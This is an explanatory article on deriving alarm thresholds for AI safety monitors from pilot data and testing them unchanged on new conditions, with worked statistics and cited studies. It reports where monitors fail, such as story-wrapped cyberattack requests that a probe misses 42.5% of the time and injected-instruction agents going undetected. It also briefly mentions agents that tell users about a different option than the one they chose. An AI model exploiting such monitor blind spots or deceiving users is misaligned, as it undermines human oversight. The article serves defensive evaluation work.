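# Deriving monitoring thresholds from a pilot set and testing them unchanged on held-out conditions

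## What is a monitoring threshold, and why test it frozen?

A monitoring threshold is the score above which an AI safety monitor raises an alarm, which can block a reply or call in a human reviewer. The monitor scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, internal activations or training runs for signs of danger. Some monitors are language models that read transcripts. Others are activation probes, which are small classifiers that work on the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. Developers usually choose the threshold using a small dataset, called the pilot set, and then apply it in settings the pilot set did not cover. Testing a threshold frozen means measuring its error rates, without adjusting it, on data that was not used to choose it.

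### Scores, error rates and ranking

The monitor raises an alarm on item x when the item's score, s(x), exceeds the threshold τ. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that raise an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of dangerous items that do. Lowering τ never reduces either rate, so setting it means trading false alarms against missed dangerous items.

Even a modest false-positive rate is a serious problem when most inputs are safe, as Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AUROC*, a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests). Suppose a service receives a million safe requests and 100 dangerous ones in a day. A monitor that catches every dangerous request but has a 1% false-positive rate would raise 10,100 alarms, of which 10,000 would be false.

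Research papers often report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random dangerous item scores above a random safe one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a random dangerous item and S⁻ that of a random safe one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. No τ appears in the formula.

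The table applies a threshold of 60 to ten invented transcripts. In the two right-hand columns, every score is 15 points higher and the threshold is still 60.

| Transcript | True status | Score | Alarm? | Score + 15 | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | 10 | No | 25 | No |
| 2 | Safe | 20 | No | 35 | No |
| 3 | Safe | 30 | No | 45 | No |
| 4 | Safe | 48 | No | 63 | Yes |
| 5 | Safe | 55 | No | 70 | Yes |
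| 6 | Dangerous | 50 | No | 65 | Yes |
| 7 | Dangerous | 64 | Yes | 79 | Yes |
| 8 | Dangerous | 70 | Yes | 85 | Yes |
| 9 | Dangerous | 78 | Yes | 93 | Yes |
| 10 | Dangerous | 85 | Yes | 100 | Yes |

With the original scores, no safe transcript raises an alarm and four of the five dangerous ones do, so the false-positive rate is 0% and the detection rate is 80%. To compute the AUROC, we pair each dangerous transcript with each safe one, which gives 25 pairs. The dangerous transcript scores higher in every pair except that of transcript 6 (dangerous) and transcript 5 (safe), so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96.

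Adding 15 points to every score doesn't change the outcome of any pair, so the AUROC is still 0.96, but the false-positive rate is now 40% and the detection rate 100%. Subtracting 15 points instead would also have kept the AUROC at 0.96, but the monitor would have raised no false alarms and caught only two of the five dangerous transcripts. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains, any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the absolute values that a threshold acts on.

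Real scores do shift, though rarely by a constant amount. Tehabsim and colleagues found that one detector gave lower scores to prompts from a curated collection of instructions than to prompts from real users. A threshold set on the curated prompts to flag 5% of benign prompts was therefore too low for prompts from real users. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign ones, depending on the language model.

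### Three claims about a monitor

Someone who reports that a monitor "works" may be making any of three claims. The ranking claim is that the monitor scores dangerous items higher than safe ones. The pilot claim is that a particular threshold gives the stated false-positive and detection rates on data like the pilot set. The transfer claim is that the same threshold gives the same rates under new conditions. A condition is one setting in which people use the monitor, such as one training method in one period.

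A detector that ranks attacks above most benign prompts can still miss most attacks at a given threshold. For one family of jailbreaks, which append a string of adversarial text to a harmful request, Tehabsim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.942 on the model Llama-2. At a threshold that flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, the detector caught only 11.4% of these attacks. Lowering the threshold until it flagged 7.6% of benign prompts raised detection to 100%, because the attacks' scores fell in a narrow band above those of most benign prompts and just below the first threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure, as distinct from a ranking failure, in which the scores do not separate attacks from benign prompts.

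A monitor's AUROC also doesn't predict how close its false-positive rate will be to the target on new data. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared six monitors of harmful responses in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, all with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.996. They set each threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% on calibration data, but the actual rates on test data ranged from 0.2% to 6.8%. Two of the probes had nearly the same AUROC, 0.972 and 0.971, yet their false-positive rates on test data were 2.5% and 6.8%.

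The step from the pilot claim to the transfer claim is just as uncertain. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined it for software that finds cars in laser-scanner data. Their system discards any detection whose uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, and the target limits the share of wrong detections among those it keeps. They call a threshold transferred when it is set in one condition and applied unchanged in another. When each scanner frame was counted as an independent observation, transfer to rain broke the limit even though the AUROC had not decreased. But frames from one recording resemble each other, and when whole recordings were the unit, there was too little data to tell whether transfer broke the limit. The result is only suggestive, but it shows how a check on ranking could miss a broken limit. For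 systems that monitor misuse of AI models, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports that thresholds set on early weeks fired on 12% of later clean weeks, against a nominal 1%.

Only applying the frozen threshold to new conditions tests the transfer claim. Measuring the AUROC there tests the ranking claim again on other data. Choosing a new threshold there and reporting its error rates supports a pilot claim about that threshold but does not test the old one. Gao draws a similar distinction in a ladder of claims about activation probes. The top rung, a valid alarm policy, requires among other things a threshold locked on independent data and error rates measured at that threshold. None of the four settings in the audit reached it. In one setting, with agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none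 of 38 dangerous cases at the threshold locked for a 5% false-positive rate.

### Why the threshold comes before the labels

The threshold is tested unchanged, even if the new data call for a different one, because an operator needs a threshold in place when the first new item arrives. At that point nobody knows whether the item is dangerous, which is why a monitor is needed, so the operator can't use that knowledge to choose a new threshold.

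*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) studies classifiers that pass or block each exchange between a user and a model. Human annotators, or a language model applying the operator's written policy, can establish the right verdict offline, but these labels come late and cost money. Labeling all live traffic is impractical, and the traffic changes as usage evolves and attackers adapt. The operator can count alarms without labels, but if alarms double, the operator cannot tell from the count alone whether danger has doubled or the scores of harmless items have shifted.

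The monitored model changes too. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, notes that developers routinely compress or fine-tune a deployed model without updating the probe. Duan trained probes on two base models and applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. The AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of the test cases after compression and in 43% after LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. New conditions can therefore worsen the probe's ranking as well as make the threshold unsuitable, and a frozen test measures the combined effect.

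If a threshold is chosen using labels from the new conditions, the test results are for a monitor that no operator could have had. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), on finding training images whose labels an attacker has altered, compares detectors at the cut-off where each catches 90% of the altered labels. This comparison is fair, but as the paper notes, a defender could not set those cut-offs without already knowing which labels are altered. A fixed rule that doesn't need this knowledge caught 91.3% in one attack and 67.7% in another. An operator can later recalibrate by labelling a sample from the new conditions and using it to reset the threshold. Until then, users are subject to the old threshold's error rates.

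### A documented case: misuse probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes Google later deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

The group chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data, which served as the pilot set. It gave false alarms on ordinary benign prompts a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, because real attacks are very rare and it wanted almost no false alarms in ordinary use. The validation data held only short prompts of these two kinds. The test data covered nine kinds, and the group deliberately made it differ from the validation data so that the threshold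 would not be fitted to the test distribution. For example, the ordinary short prompts were all about coding in the test data but unrelated to coding in the validation data.

The table gives results at a single threshold for the probe that the group selected for further experiments. "Hard negatives" are harmless questions about cybersecurity that resemble attacks.

| Test data | Kind present in training data? | Kind present in validation data? | Error rate |
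|---|---|---|---|
| *Benign prompts flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary, short | Yes | Yes | 0.7% |
| Hard negatives, short | Yes | No | 6.7% |
| Hard negatives, several turns | Yes | No | 11.5% |
| Ordinary, very long | No | No | 1.2% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short | Yes | Yes | 8.6% |
| Several turns | Yes | No | 26.3% |
| Very long | No | No | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | 2.4% |
| Attacks hidden in a story by another model | No | No | 42.5% |

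A single false-positive rate or detection rate would describe this monitor badly. A held-out condition is one whose data played no part in choosing the score, the rule or the threshold, and only the four rows with "No" in both columns come close to that. The error rate was low in three of them, but in the fourth the probe missed more than 40% of attacks. Evidently, an operator can't tell where a threshold will fail just from knowing which conditions are unfamiliar. These figures don't show whether the story-wrapped attacks ranked poorly or merely scored below the threshold. Kramár and colleagues picked this probe out of many after comparing test results, so the test data had some influence on which figures appear in the table, though none on the threshold.

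### An invented example: eight conditions

Published studies rarely vary one thing at a time, so an invented example makes the logic easier to follow. In this example, a developer trains models by four methods, A to D, in each of two periods, giving eight conditions. In each condition, a monitor scores 500 transcripts that reviewers have confirmed to be safe. The target false-positive rate is 1%.

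| Training method (invented) | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1: pilot set | A2: held out, later period |
| B | B1: pilot set | B2: held out, later period |
| C | C1: held out, new method | C2: held out, new method and later period |
| D | D1: held out, new method | D2: held out, new method and later period |

The developer uses the monitor to score the 1,000 transcripts of A1 and B1, then chooses a threshold and writes it down before scoring the 3,000 transcripts of the other six conditions. The developer does not change the threshold afterwards, whatever the result.

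A false-positive rate of exactly 1% would mean 10 false alarms in the pilot set and an average of 5 in each held-out condition. The count in a single condition varies by chance. If the true rate is 1% and the transcripts are independent, the count will be between 1 and 9 about 96% of the time. Twenty false alarms in C2, a rate of 4%, would be hard to explain by chance. All the transcripts in the invented grid are safe, so it can only be used to measure false alarms. Measuring the detection rate would require dangerous transcripts from the same conditions.

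## How is a threshold derived from a pilot set?

A developer derives a threshold by running the monitor on the pilot set and applying a rule that turns the scores into a single number. Some rules need only safe items, which are plentiful, while others also need confirmed dangerous items, which are usually scarce. The rules also differ in what they guarantee about new items, and several provide no guarantee.

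The choice of rule matters a lot when the pilot set is small. The table shows six versions of the rule applied to the ten invented transcripts from the previous section. The safe transcripts scored 10, 20, 30, 48 and 55, and the dangerous ones scored 50, 64, 70, 78 and 85.

| Rule (invented data) | Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile of safe scores, 20% target | 48 | 20% | 100% |
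| Quantile of safe scores, 1% target | 55 | 0% | 80% |
| Safe mean plus 2.33 standard deviations | 76.4 | 0% | 40% |
| Best F1 | 49 | 20% | 100% |
| Best F0.5 | 60 | 0% | 80% |
| Midpoint between the group means | 51 | 20% | 80% |

### Rules that use only safe scores

The quantile rule sets the threshold from a target false-positive rate, α. Of the n safe pilot scores, at most b = ⌊αn⌋ (αn rounded down) may exceed the threshold and raise false alarms, so the threshold is the (b + 1)-th largest safe score. With five safe transcripts, a 20% target allows one false alarm and gives a threshold of 48. Targets of 1% and 19% both allow none and give 55, because five scores are too few to distinguish them.

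De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, set thresholds for monitors that check a language model for repetitive loops while it writes. They choose the lowest threshold at which no more than a chosen share of healthy validation responses, such as 5%, trigger an alarm, and then test that threshold unchanged.

The quantile rule makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it does assume that later safe items resemble the pilot items. This assumption can fail even with a large pilot set. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, another such collection, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. With 10,000 messages, sampling error in a 1% rate is only about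 a tenth of a percentage point, so the gap reflects a difference between the collections. Cleaning the pilot set may also matter, since live traffic contains the long messages and duplicates that the WildChat sample left out.

A developer with very few safe items may prefer to set the threshold at the mean safe score plus k standard deviations. If safe scores follow a normal curve, 5% of them lie more than 1.64 standard deviations above the mean and 1% more than 2.33. This rule uses every score instead of only the few highest, so it gives a usable threshold from 20 items, which are too few to estimate a 1% quantile directly.

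This method's weakness is that it assumes safe scores follow a normal curve. Many monitors output probabilities, and safe items then tend to score near zero, with a long tail of higher scores. For a distribution of unknown shape, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the share above the mean plus k standard deviations is at most 1/(1 + k²). At k = 2.33 that limit is 15.6%, and lowering it to 1% would take k = 9.95. A few unusually high safe scores also inflate the standard deviation and push the threshold up. In the invented transcripts, the standard deviation is 18.8, and the resulting threshold of 76.4 misses three of the five dangerous ones. Standard deviations are safer as a unit for reporting thresholds set another way. In one analysis, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* sets its thresholds by quantile and then reports how many standard deviations they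 represent.

None of these rules looks at dangerous items, so none limits how many the monitor misses.

### Rules that also use dangerous examples

When the pilot set contains labelled items of both kinds, developers often choose the threshold with the best F1. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, another name for the detection rate. In counts,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

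where TP is the number of dangerous items caught, FP the number of safe items flagged and FN the number of dangerous items missed. F0.5 puts more weight on precision:

F0.5 = 1.25TP / (1.25TP + FP + 0.25FN).

One false alarm therefore counts as much as four misses. In the invented transcripts, a threshold of 49 catches all five dangerous items with one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.91 and an F0.5 of 0.86. A threshold of 60 catches four with no false alarm, for an F1 of 0.89 and an F0.5 of 0.95. So the selected threshold depends on which measure is maximized.

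Which threshold has the best F1 also depends on the mix of safe and dangerous items in the pilot set. Suppose we count each safe transcript twice, as if safe traffic were twice as common. The threshold of 49 now gives two false alarms and its F1 falls to 0.83, while the F1 at 60 stays at 0.89 and becomes the best. The false-positive rate and detection rate at each threshold stay the same. Dangerous items are much rarer in real traffic than in a balanced pilot set, so a threshold chosen by F1 on such a set is likely to be far too low for real use.

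Setting a target for F1 does not determine the false-positive rate either. *Phantom Merge* (2026) studies agents that pick one option and tell the user about another. It reports two detection thresholds with similar F1, one with higher precision and the other with higher recall. Some developers therefore also limit the false-positive rate. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) uses a language model to score whether agents have disclosed private information. It tests thresholds from 0.35 to 0.95 and chooses the one with the best F1 among those with a false-positive rate below 5%.

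The limit made no difference in that study because the rate never exceeded 1.1%. F1 was 0.923 at every threshold from 0.35 to just under 0.60, since no item in the sample scored in that range. The paper chose 0.50. A threshold of 0.72 from earlier work gave an F1 of only 0.853. The sample therefore gave good reason to reject 0.72, but no reason to prefer 0.50 to 0.36 or 0.59. That choice will matter for any new item that scores between 0.35 and 0.60.

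Another option is to require that the monitor miss nothing in the pilot data. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this for an alarm meant to detect when narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly. From a sweep between 0.1 and 0.9, it uses 0.5, the largest tested value with no misses on any of its models. At most 2.8% of the benign checkpoints raised an alarm. The sweep covered one dangerous dataset, of risky financial advice, and one benign dataset, so the absence of misses was shown only on a narrow sample. Error rates also tend to be too favourable when they are measured on the same data used to pick the best of many thresholds.

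The midpoint rule sets the threshold halfway between the mean scores of the safe and dangerous items. For the invented transcripts, these means are 32.6 and 69.4, so the threshold is 51. The midpoint minimises the total number of errors if both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread and the groups are equally common. Even then, the false-positive rate can be high. If the means are two standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.92, which many papers would report as good, but the midpoint flags 16% of safe items. For it to flag only 1%, the means would have to be 4.65 standard deviations apart. The rule is a reasonable starting point when a developer has only a few examples of each kind, but it doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate.

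### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adjusts the quantile rule so that it comes with a guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that check a model's output as it appears. Their scores measure safety, so an alarm sounds when a score falls below the threshold. For scores that measure danger, the rule is to take the lowest threshold τ that satisfies

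(k(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k(τ) is the number of the n safe pilot items that score above τ. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next safe item as if it had already raised a false alarm.

The guarantee depends on the n pilot items and a new safe item being exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. If they are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new item is equally likely to hold any rank when all n + 1 items are ordered by score. It scores above the r-th largest pilot score exactly when it ranks among the top r, which has probability r/(n + 1). The developer therefore chooses the largest r for which r/(n + 1) is at most α.

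In the invented grid of eight conditions, the pilot set has 1,000 safe transcripts and the target is 1%. Since 10/1,001 is just under 1%, the largest r is 10 and the threshold is the 10th largest score. The simple quantile gives almost the same threshold, the 11th largest score, because it allows exactly ten false alarms. The correction matters more for small pilot sets. With fewer than 99 safe items, no finite threshold meets a 1% target, and with fewer than 19, none meets a 5% target.

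Schirmer and colleagues tested the rule on solutions to mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful conversations, and the false-alarm rates stayed within their targets. Detection depended on which classifier supplied the scores. It was close to 100% on the conversations scored by a classifier trained for that task, and below 80% on those scored by a general-purpose safety classifier. The rule can instead use dangerous items to limit the share of misses, but the false-alarm rate then depends on the scores. When the group held misses to a low level, false alarms were high.

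Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a monitor that will face new conditions. In the invented grid, the guarantee covers new transcripts from A1 and B1, mixed in the same proportions as in the pilot set, but not transcripts from held-out conditions such as A2 and C1. Conformal risk control therefore strengthens the claim about the pilot conditions but doesn't test whether the threshold transfers to new ones.

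### A guarantee for the pilot set at hand

Conformal risk control limits the false-positive rate on average over all the pilot sets a developer might have drawn. The developer has only one pilot set, and the threshold derived from it may have a higher false-positive rate than average. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses the same kind of calibration to measure how much training text a model has memorised. Its threshold has a certified false-positive rate of 0.02%, but the true rate is at or below that level for only 63% of the samples that could have been drawn.

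Gao uses a stricter rule that takes its threshold from an order statistic, the score at a given rank. Suppose the pilot set has m independent safe units, and let T be the r-th largest of their scores. If T is the threshold, its true false-positive rate q is the share of all safe units, including future ones, that score above T. We can't observe q, but we can work out how it varies from one pilot set to another.

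For each pilot score, consider the share of all safe units that score higher. A randomly chosen safe unit has a 1% chance of being in the top 1%, a 5% chance of being in the top 5%, and so on, so these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if no scores tie. The r-th largest score has the r-th smallest share, so q is the r-th smallest of m independent uniform numbers. It therefore follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, whose mean is r/(m + 1), the same probability that appeared in conformal risk control.

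The whole distribution allows a stronger statement than its mean does. The true rate q exceeds α only if fewer than r of the m shares are at or below α. Each share has probability α of being that small, so the number that are follows a binomial distribution, and

Pr(q > α) = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, r − 1.

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from m. The developer picks an acceptable risk δ, often 5%, and takes the largest r for which this probability is at most δ. The rank depends only on m, α and δ, so the developer can calculate it before seeing any scores.

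The strictest possible choice within the pilot set is r = 1, a threshold at the largest safe score. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)ᵐ, and requiring it to be at most δ gives the minimum size of the pilot set:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For 95% confidence, this is 59 units for a 5% false-positive rate and 299 for a 1% rate. If there are fewer, even the largest score is too low to certify, and Gao's rule sets no threshold at all. A developer who wants a lower threshold, and so a higher detection rate, needs more units:

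| Threshold placed at | Safe units needed for a 5% rate | Safe units needed for a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 59 | 299 |
| 2nd largest | 93 | 473 |
| 3rd largest | 124 | 628 |
| 5th largest | 181 | 913 |

The invented pilot set has 1,000 transcripts, which is enough to certify the 5th largest score as a threshold but not the 6th. The next table compares this certified threshold with the other two, assuming the transcripts are independent.

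| Rule (invented pilot set, 1% target) | Threshold placed at | False alarms in the pilot set | Average true rate | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple quantile | 11th largest | 10 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 10th largest | 9 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 46% |
| Certified rank | 5th largest | 4 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3% |

A developer who uses the simple quantile is therefore more likely than not to exceed the target, even if nothing changes after the pilot. The certified rule avoids this by setting the threshold for about half the permitted rate, but it misses some cases that the simple quantile would catch. In one of Gao's settings, which uses a probe to predict refusals, the simple quantile threshold for a 10% target flagged 11.4% of the negative cases and caught 81.3% of the refusals. The certified threshold flagged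 8.7% and caught 77.8%.

The same calculation can also limit misses. Setting the threshold just below the lowest of the scores of 59 independent dangerous items gives 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 5% of such items. With only ten dangerous items and no misses, the pilot set shows with the same confidence only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

Gao's bound requires independent units from one distribution, and exchangeability alone isn't enough. If transcripts from the same condition resemble each other, the 1,000 in the invented pilot set provide less information than 1,000 independent transcripts would. Ties between scores make the bound more conservative, as long as the monitor raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold.

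The bound also applies to the pilot conditions taken together, so it may not hold for each one separately. All four transcripts above the certified threshold could come from B1, where they would be 0.8% of the 500, and none from A1. To limit the rate in each condition, the developer could treat the two as separate pilot sets and use the higher of the two resulting thresholds. With 500 transcripts per condition, the certified threshold for a 1% rate is the 2nd largest score. Each condition's limit would then hold with 95% confidence, and both limits would hold at once with at least 90% confidence.

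Some papers use a more general tool, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. As *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) recounts, the three statisticians proved it in 1956 and Pascal Massart found its sharp constant in 1990. It limits the gap between the distribution of a sample and that of the population it came from. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, apply it to the simple quantile. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false-positive rate is at most

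α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

With 1,000 transcripts and 95% confidence, the inequality's margin is 4.3 percentage points. The inequality therefore certifies the simple quantile in the invented example only at 5.3%, while the order-statistic bound certifies the same threshold at 1.7%. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 18,400 transcripts. That margin still equals the entire 1% target, so the threshold would have to be at the largest score, which the order-statistic rule can certify at 1% with 299 transcripts. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) uses a one-sided version, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ) and reduces the 18,400 to about 15,000.

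The inequality requires so much data because it covers every possible threshold at once, including those in the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is about five times as large as at the 1% tail. This is useful to a developer who wants to see the whole curve of false-positive rates before choosing a threshold. For a target fixed in advance, the order-statistic rule is clearly better.

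### What counts as one alarm

All these rules count units, and the unit should be whatever an alarm interrupts. A monitor may score every step of an agent's run, but if one alarm stops the whole run, the user experiences the false-positive rate per run. Gao shows how the two rates differ. If each of n independent items in a safe run has probability p of raising an alarm, the run raises at least one with probability

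1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the false-alarm rate per item is p = 5% and items are independent, the rate per run is 22.6% for five items, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. Items in a run are rarely independent, so a developer can't work out the rate per run from the rate per item alone. For ten items, the rate per run could be anywhere from 5%, if the same runs raise false alarms at every item, to 50%, if each false alarm falls in a different run.

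Scoring each run by its highest item score fixes this. A run raises an alarm exactly when that score exceeds the threshold, so the developer can apply any of the rules above to the highest scores of the safe runs. De Negri and colleagues' threshold works this way. A healthy response of up to 4,096 tokens counts as one false alarm if the monitor flags any token in it.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, do the same for a monitor that stops coding agents when they seem likely to fail. The monitor scores a run after step 5 and every three steps after that. For GPT-based agents, the researchers calibrated the threshold on 90 successful runs, aiming to stop at most 5% of them. That allows four wrongly stopped runs, so the threshold sits just above the fifth-highest of the runs' maximum scores.

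The 90 runs contained 348 scored checks. If the group had allowed 5% of checks to cross the threshold, 17 could have crossed it. If each of those were in a different run, they would have stopped 19% of the successful runs. Adding checks within a run doesn't enlarge the pilot set. If the monitor in the invented grid scored every transcript at ten points, the developer would have 10,000 scores but still only 1,000 units, and the certified threshold would be the 5th largest of the 1,000 transcripts' maximum scores.

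The same compounding occurs when a monitor combines several scores. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, monitor robots with one score for the current situation and another for the predicted result of the next action. They calibrate a threshold for each score on successful runs and raise an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. Two thresholds that each stop 5% of successful runs will together stop between 5% and 10%. To meet a single target for the whole monitor, a developer would have to calibrate the combined alarm. The group also lets its thresholds vary during a run, since normal scores differ between phases of a task. If the developer sets a separate 5% quantile at each moment, false alarms accumulate over the run just as they do with a constant threshold. The group also tries a band that contains whole successful runs with a chosen probability, which avoids this accumulation.

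A threshold set on maxima also depends on the number of checks in a run, because a longer run has more chances to cross it. Liang and colleagues suggest this as one reason their threshold transferred unevenly. With the same coding agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, the frozen threshold stopped 1.0% of otherwise successful runs on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro. The monitor ranked failures about equally well on both. Successful runs had a median of 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, a difference of only one check, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Liang and colleagues also mention a shift in the scores of successful runs, which seems the more likely cause.

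The small size of the pilot set can't explain the 27.8% rate either. If the 90 runs were independent, the order-statistic bound would put the true rate at which runs exceed the fifth largest maximum below about 10%, with 95% confidence. The much higher observed rate suggests that successful runs on SWE-bench Pro are not exchangeable with those in the pilot set.

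## How does validation become circular?

Validation is circular when the evidence used to test a threshold also helped to choose it, either directly or through an earlier decision. StopLoss halted 27.8% of successful SWE-bench Pro runs, and this figure is informative because Liang and colleagues had already fixed the threshold. If they had chosen the threshold on those same runs to halt at most 5% of them, it would have halted at most 5% whatever the scores were.

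Neuroscientists call this problem "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to decide what to test and then to test it. In monitoring, this can happen through the threshold, the choice of score or rule, related items on both sides of a split, the labels, or repeated tests on the same held-out set.

### Setting and testing a threshold on the same data

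Suppose a developer applies the quantile rule to 20 safe items with a 5% target. The rule allows one false alarm, so the measured false-positive rate on those items is 5%. The average true rate, from the formula r/(m + 1) in the previous section, is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 100 items and a 1% target, the measured rate is 1% and the average true rate is 2%. With 1,000 items and the same 1% target, the average true rate falls to 1.1%, which nearly removes the bias. Even then, the measured rate only repeats the target, as it would for a monitor that gave random scores.

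Choosing a threshold for its accuracy on a set of data makes the detection rate in that data look too good. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect for a depression questionnaire by simulating studies of different sizes. The researchers picked the best cut-off for each simulated study and compared the results with those of a fixed cut-off in the full database. Studies of 100 people overstated sensitivity (the detection rate) by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 points for 200 people, 2.2 for 500 and 1.8 for 1,000. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* gives the same warning about small samples, citing Leeflang and colleagues.

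Medical reviewers treat failure to fix a cut-off in advance as a defect in a study's design. *Predicting the Invasiveness of Pulmonary Adenocarcinomas in Pure Ground-Glass Nodules*, a review of lung scan studies, rated every study it included at high risk of bias for this reason. The studies' cut-offs for a nodule's maximum diameter ranged from 8.5 to 17.2 mm. The reviewers used cut-offs from these earlier studies in their own test on new patients.

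Some AI researchers openly set and test thresholds on the same data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compares 15 detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Liu sets each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the same benign texts used to score the detector, and notes that this favours the detectors. Every detector gets the same advantage, so the comparison is still reasonable. The detection rates are less useful to an operator, who must choose the threshold in advance.

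A circular test can still be informative if the monitor does badly on it, because a monitor that warns too often on its own calibration data is unlikely to warn less often elsewhere. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained probes to warn when a robot controlled by the OpenVLA model is about to fail. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from a run with undistorted images, then counted warnings in the same run. At most 5% of steps could exceed the threshold, but nothing limited how many separate warnings those steps produced. Even the probe with the fewest warnings gave 3.32 per episode. Mahato and Ren call this a calibration check and do not present it as an estimate of future false alarms.

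### How well can pure noise do?

The bias is much larger when the units are whole conditions, because there are so few of them. Suppose, for this calculation only, that methods A and B in the invented grid produce safe models and methods C and D produce dangerous ones. That gives four safe and four dangerous conditions. The monitor gives each condition one random score.

When the eight conditions are ranked from lowest score to highest, their four safe and four dangerous labels can fall in 70 orders, which are equally likely if the scores are random. A cut-off with s safe and d dangerous conditions below it classifies s + (4 − d) conditions correctly, or 4 + (s − d). The best cut-off is therefore the one below which safe conditions most outnumber dangerous ones. This lead, s − d, is at least m in C(8, 4 + m) of the 70 orders. It is at least 2 in 28 of them, so the best cut-off classifies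 at least six of the eight conditions correctly in 40% of cases. Its average accuracy over all 70 orders is 67%.

By contrast, a frozen cut-off at the median of the score distribution has a 50% chance of classifying each condition correctly, so its average accuracy is 50%. The table compares both kinds of cut-off for a single random metric and for the best of ten independent ones.

| Conditions classified correctly (invented, random scores) | One metric, fitted cut-off | Best of ten, fitted cut-offs | One metric, frozen cut-off | Best of ten, frozen cut-offs |
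|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 8 | 40% | 99% | 14% | 79% |
| At least 7 of 8 | 11% | 70% | 4% | 30% |
| All 8 | 1.4% | 13% | 0.4% | 4% |

A developer who tries ten useless metrics, fits a cut-off to each and reports the best one has a 70% chance of reporting at least 88% accuracy. That chance rises above 92% if the developer also decides afterwards whether high or low scores mean danger. Metrics computed from the same activations are usually correlated, so ten of them amount to fewer than ten independent tries.

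Adding conditions reduces the bias slowly. With 40 conditions, half of them dangerous, the best cut-off for a single random metric averages 59% accuracy, and with 100 it averages 56%.

### Choosing the score or rule after seeing the results

The ten-metric calculation also applies to choices that don't look like threshold-setting. A developer may compare several layers of a model, several ways of averaging token scores, or an F1 rule and a quantile rule, and keep whichever does best on the held-out conditions. Even if the threshold comes only from the pilot set, the developer has then used the held-out conditions to help choose the monitor.

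Researchers may not notice that their validation is circular. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* praises an early study for stating openly that it chose its time windows after inspecting the data. More often, researchers alternate between preliminary plots and tests for months, until they lose track of which came first.

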